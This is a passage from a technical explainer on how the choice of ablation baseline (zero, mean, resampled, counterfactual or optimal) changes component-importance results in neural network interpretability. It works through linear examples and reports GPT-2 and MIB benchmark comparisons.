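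They still expect that much greater robustness is achievable, and they call their current search relatively primitive. They suggest, among other things, concentrating it on sums of subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the batch. Those are the subcomponents that stay on when researchers combine explanations, so this search would test the combinations that matter most for that purpose.

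## How the ablation baseline changes the result

SPD and VPD weaken parts by many amounts and in many combinations, but a fully ablated part always contributes zero. Other methods replace the part's value with its mean, or with its value on another input. This choice of baseline can change the effect of removing the same part by a factor of ten, even when the effect is measured exactly.

### Five replacement values

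Researchers mainly use five replacements for a part's activation a.

| Ablation | Replacement for a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What changes if the part contributes nothing? |
| Mean | The average of a over a set of inputs | What depends on the part departing from its average? |
| Resampled | The part's value on a randomly drawn input | What changes if the part responds to an unrelated input? |
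| Counterfactual | The part's value on a matched input that differs in one chosen respect | How much does the part contribute to the model's response to that difference? |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | How well can the rest of the network do without information from the part? |

The effect of mean ablation depends on which inputs the mean is taken over. For example, a part of the model might signal that the next word is a year. If every prompt in a task calls for a year, that signal is always present, so replacing the part's output with its mean over the task preserves the signal. Using the mean over ordinary text would remove most of it.

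Counterfactual ablation requires someone to design matched inputs. For the task of predicting a later year, Li and Janson follow earlier work and change a prompt such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" so that the first year ends in 01. This makes nearly any two digits a valid answer while keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

Changing the matched input, or counterfactual, can change which ability the experiment tests. In MIB's multiple-choice questions, one counterfactual moves the right answer to another place in the list, another replaces the labels A to D with 1 to 4, and a third changes the object in the question but not the answer. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual for indirect object identification (IOI) swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than producing the right name. For some tasks,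 especially broad ones, suitable pairs may be impossible to construct.

Zero, mean, resampled and optimal replacements contain no information about the current input, so Li and Janson call them total ablations. Counterfactual ablation is partial. The matched input shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement can still carry useful information about it. Adding random noise to an activation is also partial.

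### A linear example

Take the network y = wx with w = 1, where the input x has mean 3 and variance 1. Replacing x with a constant c changes the output by c − x. The average squared change is

E[(x − c)²] = 1 + (3 − c)²

which is 10 for c = 0 and 1 for c = 3. No constant does better than the mean, so the optimal replacement here is also 3. A resampled value x′ has its own variance of 1, which adds to that of x and gives a squared change of 2.

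The counterfactual result depends on the matched input. Suppose x = 3 + s + t, where s is the task-relevant part, with variance 0.1, and t is everything else, with variance 0.9. If the matched input has a new random s but the same t, the expected squared change in x is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

The table also shows a second network, which outputs x² for an input x that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The counterfactual input has the opposite sign.

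| Replacement | Squared change, y = x | Squared change, y = x² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 2 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 0.2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

The second network outputs 1 for both inputs, but mean ablation changes the output because it replaces x with its mean, 0, a value that x never takes. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to replace a part with if the loss is a squared distance and the output depends linearly on the part, with a slope that doesn't vary with the part's value. In a nonlinear network, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

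Mean ablation of an activation is equivalent to a change in the weights. If the network is y = wx + b, replacing x with its mean μ gives

y = wμ + b = 0 · x + (b + wμ)

Mean-ablating the activation sets the weight to zero and adds wμ, here 3, to the bias. Zeroing the weight without correcting the bias raises the squared change from 1 to 10. In a layer with many inputs, mean-ablating activation i sets column i of the weight matrix to zero and adds μᵢ times that column to the bias vector.

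Optimal ablation has the same form with a different constant. Resampled ablation doesn't fit this form, because the replacement value changes with every draw. A mean that varies by token position, which Li and Janson use to ablate single components, doesn't fit either, because an ordinary bias is the same at every position.

The baseline can also reverse the ranking of two inputs. If we add a second, independent input x₂ with mean 0 and variance 4, the output becomes y = x₁ + x₂. With zero as the baseline, removing x₁ gives a squared change of 10 and removing x₂ gives 4. With the mean as the baseline, the changes are 1 and 4. So x₁ is the better input to keep if an engineer can't adjust the bias, and x₂ is better if they can.

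### How the baseline enters each method

In a path-integrated gradient, the baseline sets the end of the path and therefore the total of the scores. In the example with two inputs, the scores are 10 and 4 with zero as the baseline, for a total of 14, and 1 and 4 with the mean, for a total of 5. Completeness holds in both cases, so checking that the scores add up can't show which baseline suits the question.

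A more accurate estimator doesn't remove the effect of the baseline. Suppose y = x, where x has mean 3 and variance 1, and a mask m scales x from its original value at m = 1 to zero at m = 0. The squared change in y along this path is (1 − m)²x². The first-order Taylor estimate of the ablation effect is 0 because the slope is zero at m = 1. One step of the midpoint rule gives the exact average effect, 10, but 9 of that comes from removing the mean, which is the same for every input.

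A measured curve also depends on the baseline. The curves for all baselines coincide at m = 1, where the network is intact. At m = 0.5, the average squared change is 2.5 on the path to zero, 0.25 on the path to the mean and 0.5 on resampled paths. Measuring more points would make each curve smoother but would not remove the differences between them.

Resampling also requires averaging over many paths, because each draw has its own end point. The input x = 3 equals the mean, so the path to the mean has no length and the change is exactly 0. A resampled path might end at 2 or at 4.5, with squared changes of 1 and 2.25, and the average over all draws is 1. If x is normally distributed, estimating that average with a standard error of 0.1 takes 200 draws. Drawing a new replacement and a new uniform mask at every step avoids computing a separate integral for each draw, because the negative of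 the average slope still equals the average resampled effect.

Optimal constants are harder to use with some methods, because the best constant for a part depends on which other parts are ablated. Li and Janson could not use them in ACDC or edge attribution patching (EAP), which would have needed new constants for every candidate circuit. UGS can learn them alongside its masks, because both receive gradients.

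The baseline determines whether the two-part network, f = min(1, m₁ + m₂), has a joint effect. If each part outputs 1 on every input, its mean is also 1, so mean-ablating both parts changes nothing. The Taylor estimates of zero would then be correct, and they are wrong only for deleting both parts without replacement.

### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

A replacement can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion means later layers lose information about the current input. Spoofing means the replacement inserts misleading information. The model may then respond as if it had received a different input, or the replacement may conflict with the remaining activations in a way that never occurred during training.

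Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and uses one of its parts to distinguish them. Without that part's information, a sensible output is 50% for each class. If the part instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier assigns 100% probability to the wrong class, and the KL divergence is infinite.

If the classifier is 99% confident instead of certain, the divergences are finite. An output of 50% for each class gives a divergence of 0.64. Resampling leaves the value unchanged half the time and switches it the other half, which gives an average divergence of 2.25. This is about 3.5 times as large, although both replacements remove the same information.

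The argument for optimal ablation starts with G(c), the average loss when the constant c replaces the part. A random replacement that is independent of the input gives the average of G over the values drawn, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. The constant that minimizes G therefore does the least harm of any total ablation. Any extra harm from another total ablation must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no information about the input either.

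In the linear example, deletion accounts for a squared change of 1. Spoofing adds 9 with a zero baseline and 1 with resampling. The optimal constant may not remove all spoofing, since every value the part can take may give later layers false information.

### Optimal ablation on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the replacements on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately and measured the KL divergence from the intact model. They found the optimal constants by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The third column of the table gives the optimal-ablation effect as a share of the effect under each replacement, for the median component. "Counterfactual mean" is the component's average over the counterfactual prompts.

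| Replacement | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, about eight ninths of the zero-ablation effect disappears when a well-chosen constant replaces the zero. By the argument above, that share comes from spoofing. Two thirds of the mean-ablation effect and more than four fifths of the resampled effect also disappear. Gradient descent may not find the best constant, in which case the true share of spoofing is higher.

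Zero ablation also ranks the components differently from the other methods. Its rank correlation with counterfactual ablation is 0.59, while the other methods all exceed 0.8. The high correlation for optimal ablation is evidence in its favor only to the extent that counterfactual effects are a good standard. Li and Janson consider counterfactual effects the best earlier measure of deletion where suitable input pairs exist, because matched inputs rarely produce conflicting signals.

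For the median component, the optimal effect is 88.9% of the counterfactual effect, but the average counterfactual effect is more than eight times the average optimal effect. The gap must therefore be much larger for some components with large effects. One plausible reason is that counterfactual prompts contain other names, so a head that copies names would put a wrong name into the computation as well as leaving out the right one.

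For circuits, Li and Janson used UGS to find the best edges under each replacement. With 1,000 edges on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The optimal constants were the same at every token position except for the padding token at the start, which was left unchanged.

The baseline also changed how a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand compared with other circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's. Under the other replacements, circuits with fewer edges had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since a careful analysis should have found most of the important parts. Their argument assumes that the hand-made circuit is close to correct,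 which the tests by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso put in doubt.

Part of the lower loss could also come from fitting the constants to the task. One constant vector for each component of GPT-2 small amounts to about 19,000 trained numbers. These carry no information about individual prompts, but they can make the model more likely to give answers that are common in the task.

The choice of replacement also affects where researchers locate a stored fact. In causal tracing, they corrupt the subject of a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restore the activations of a few layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. The original method corrupts the subject's embeddings with random noise, but Li and Janson replaced the embeddings with an optimal constant in GPT-2 XL.

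Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability with noise and 42.6% with the constant. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The constant therefore concentrates the effect in fewer layers. This makes the result easier to interpret, but doesn't prove that it is more accurate, because nobody knows where these facts are actually located.

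A single constant can also be too crude. Suppose a part outputs −1 or 1 and the next layer passes the value on. Replacing the part's output with the best single constant, 0, gives a squared change of 1, while choosing the better of two constants for each input leaves the output unchanged. Li and Janson suggest using several constants to test whether a part sorts inputs into a few classes. Because the choice of constant depends on the input, this is no longer a total ablation.

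### Replacement values in MIB

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues compared counterfactual, mean and optimal replacements, scoring the edges with EAP each time. CMD (lower is better) measures distance from the full model's behaviour, and AUROC (higher is better) measures recovery of a known circuit.

| Test | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
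| CMD, Qwen on IOI | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| CMD, Qwen on multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, known circuit | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual replacement gave a lower CMD than mean replacement in all eleven combinations of model and task, averaging 0.08 compared with 0.19. Learning optimal constants took too long on the larger models, so results for optimal constants are available only for the two small models and the known circuit.

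However, MIB always evaluates circuits with counterfactual ablation, whichever replacement the method used to find them. Mueller and colleagues note that this favours circuits found with counterfactual replacements. AUROC against the known circuit avoids this bias because it requires no ablation at evaluation, and by that measure the order reverses. The differences are only 0.04 and 0.05 in one small network, so they don't establish that constants are better in general.

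Mueller and colleagues also learned the optimal constant for each component in advance, to predict the right answer, whereas Li and Janson learned the constants together with the circuit. A small circuit leaves out most of the network, and constants fitted to removing one component may not suit removing hundreds. MIB is therefore a weak test of optimal ablation for circuits.

Whether the ablation baseline matters more than integration depends on the model. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP-IG has the same CMD as EAP, while switching EAP to mean ablation raises CMD by a lot. In Qwen on the same task, integration lowers CMD far more than switching to mean ablation raises it.

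The effect of the baseline also depends on the metric. On CPR, which measures how well the circuits perform the task, counterfactual replacement scored 0.26 for Qwen on IOI, while the mean scored 0.71 and the optimal constants 0.70. On a private test set with unfamiliar names, the mean's score fell to 0.34, while the optimal constants scored 0.75.

### Zero as a baseline for weights

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD avoids choosing a baseline in activation space because it works on parameters. VPD does not require a replacement activation, but its masks still shrink weights towards zero, which for a single matrix is equivalent to shrinking an activation.

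A subcomponent UVᵀ with mask m adds m(Vᵀa)U to the output. This is equivalent to scaling its inner activation Vᵀa by m, so setting m = 0 zero-ablates the inner activation. A mean baseline would also add the constant (1 − m)μU, where μ is the average inner activation, but VPD's masks don't include this term.

There are still good reasons to use zero as the baseline here. The subcomponents add up to the original weights, so setting one to zero leaves a term out of the sum. Every masked network is the original architecture with some setting of its weights.

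For parts that are rarely active, zero is also close to the mean. If an inner activation is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, ablating it causes an average squared change of 0.01 with a zero baseline and 0.0099 with a mean baseline. Few of VPD's subcomponents are causally important at a typical token position, so this may roughly apply to many of them.

Training matters even more, because SPD and VPD train the decomposition so that shrinking an unimportant subcomponent does little harm. To the extent that this succeeds, it doesn't matter whether the subcomponent is left at zero, half or full strength. The adversarial tests showed that it succeeds for most random masks but not for every combination.

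Dropout uses a similar idea in ordinary training by setting random activations to zero, so the network learns to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that zero ablation then measures deletion fairly accurately, but that the network also learns to spread its computations over redundant parts, which makes them harder to locate. SPD and VPD avoid this side effect because they leave the original network unchanged and train only its decomposition.

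VPD's training covers weakening a subcomponent's activation but not replacing it with other values. Suppose a subcomponent responds to biology and has an inner activation of 0.1 on a passage about sport. The masks test values between 0 and 0.1. Resampling from a biology passage might set the activation to 5 and change the output considerably. The subcomponent would then be unimportant under VPD's definition but have a large effect under resampling.

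Training doesn't make it harmless to ablate important subcomponents, so the size of the effect still depends on the zero baseline. In the linear example, a subcomponent whose inner activation has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 would have an effect of 10, of which 9 comes from the constant part of the activation.

### Biases and constant contributions

Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent of this kind while studying how their language model closes brackets. After "< u , v", the intact model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Their circuit used three output subcomponents of the last attention layer at that position. Removing two of them lowered the probability only to 0.498, but removing the third essentially destroyed the model's performance. They call this third subcomponent an output "bias" and suspect that it mainly sets the typical size of the activations.

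The model's normalisation may help explain the damage. It divides activations by their root mean square, so removing a large constant makes all the other normalised values larger. For example, if an activation vector has two coordinates, a constant 3 and a signal of 1, the signal is 0.45 after normalisation. Setting the constant to zero raises it to 1.41, so later layers would receive a signal more than three times as strong.

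Mean ablation would keep such a constant and might do much less harm, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not test it. But lost constants don't explain all the damage from zeroing. The second-to-last attention layer has a similar subcomponent. Keeping it while removing the circuit's other output subcomponents from that layer still lowered the probability of ">" below 0.001 under adversarial masks.

Even "set the weights to zero" is ambiguous for a neuron with a bias. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight of 1, an input of 3 and a bias of 2, so its output is 5. Setting the incoming weight to zero leaves an output of 2, while setting the outgoing weight to zero removes the neuron's contribution completely. The path that Yvinec and colleagues use in SInGE shrinks the neuron's weight vector to zero, so for this neuron it would end at a constant output of 2 unless it also shrank the bias.

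Engineers can take advantage of this ambiguity when pruning, because they want a good small network and are free to adjust the constants. Some methods multiply a block's output by a learned factor γ and add a learned constant β. When γ reaches zero, the block outputs β, which training has already adjusted to keep the loss low. Li and Janson note that this procedure resembles optimal ablation, although its purpose isn't to measure importance. Scores based on plain zeroing would overstate how much pruning such a block increases the loss.

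### Baselines other than zero for weights

A weight path can also end at the weights of another network, such as the input-copying network that Feng and colleagues used for image restoration. Their scores therefore reflect what the restoration network does beyond copying the image, whereas scores from a path to zero would also have included the copying.

Fine-tuning a finished model on new data provides a natural baseline of the same kind. If W₀ is a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W₁ is the same matrix afterwards, the path is

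W(m) = W₀ + m(W₁ − W₀)

At m = 1 this is the fine-tuned matrix W₁, and at m = 0 it is the earlier matrix W₀. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the difference W₁ − W₀ alone, though they have not yet tried it. Masking the difference's subcomponents would show which changes from fine-tuning matter on a given input, without removing abilities the model already had.

In the linear example, suppose fine-tuning moved w from 0.9 to 1. Returning w to 0.9 causes an average squared change of 0.1, while setting it to zero causes one of 10. The first figure measures what fine-tuning added, and the second measures everything the weight does, including the effect of the constant 3.

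The same formula would work with the random weights from before training as the baseline, and would then measure what training as a whole added. But a random matrix sends random signals to later layers, so this baseline would insert misleading information as well as remove what the network had learned.
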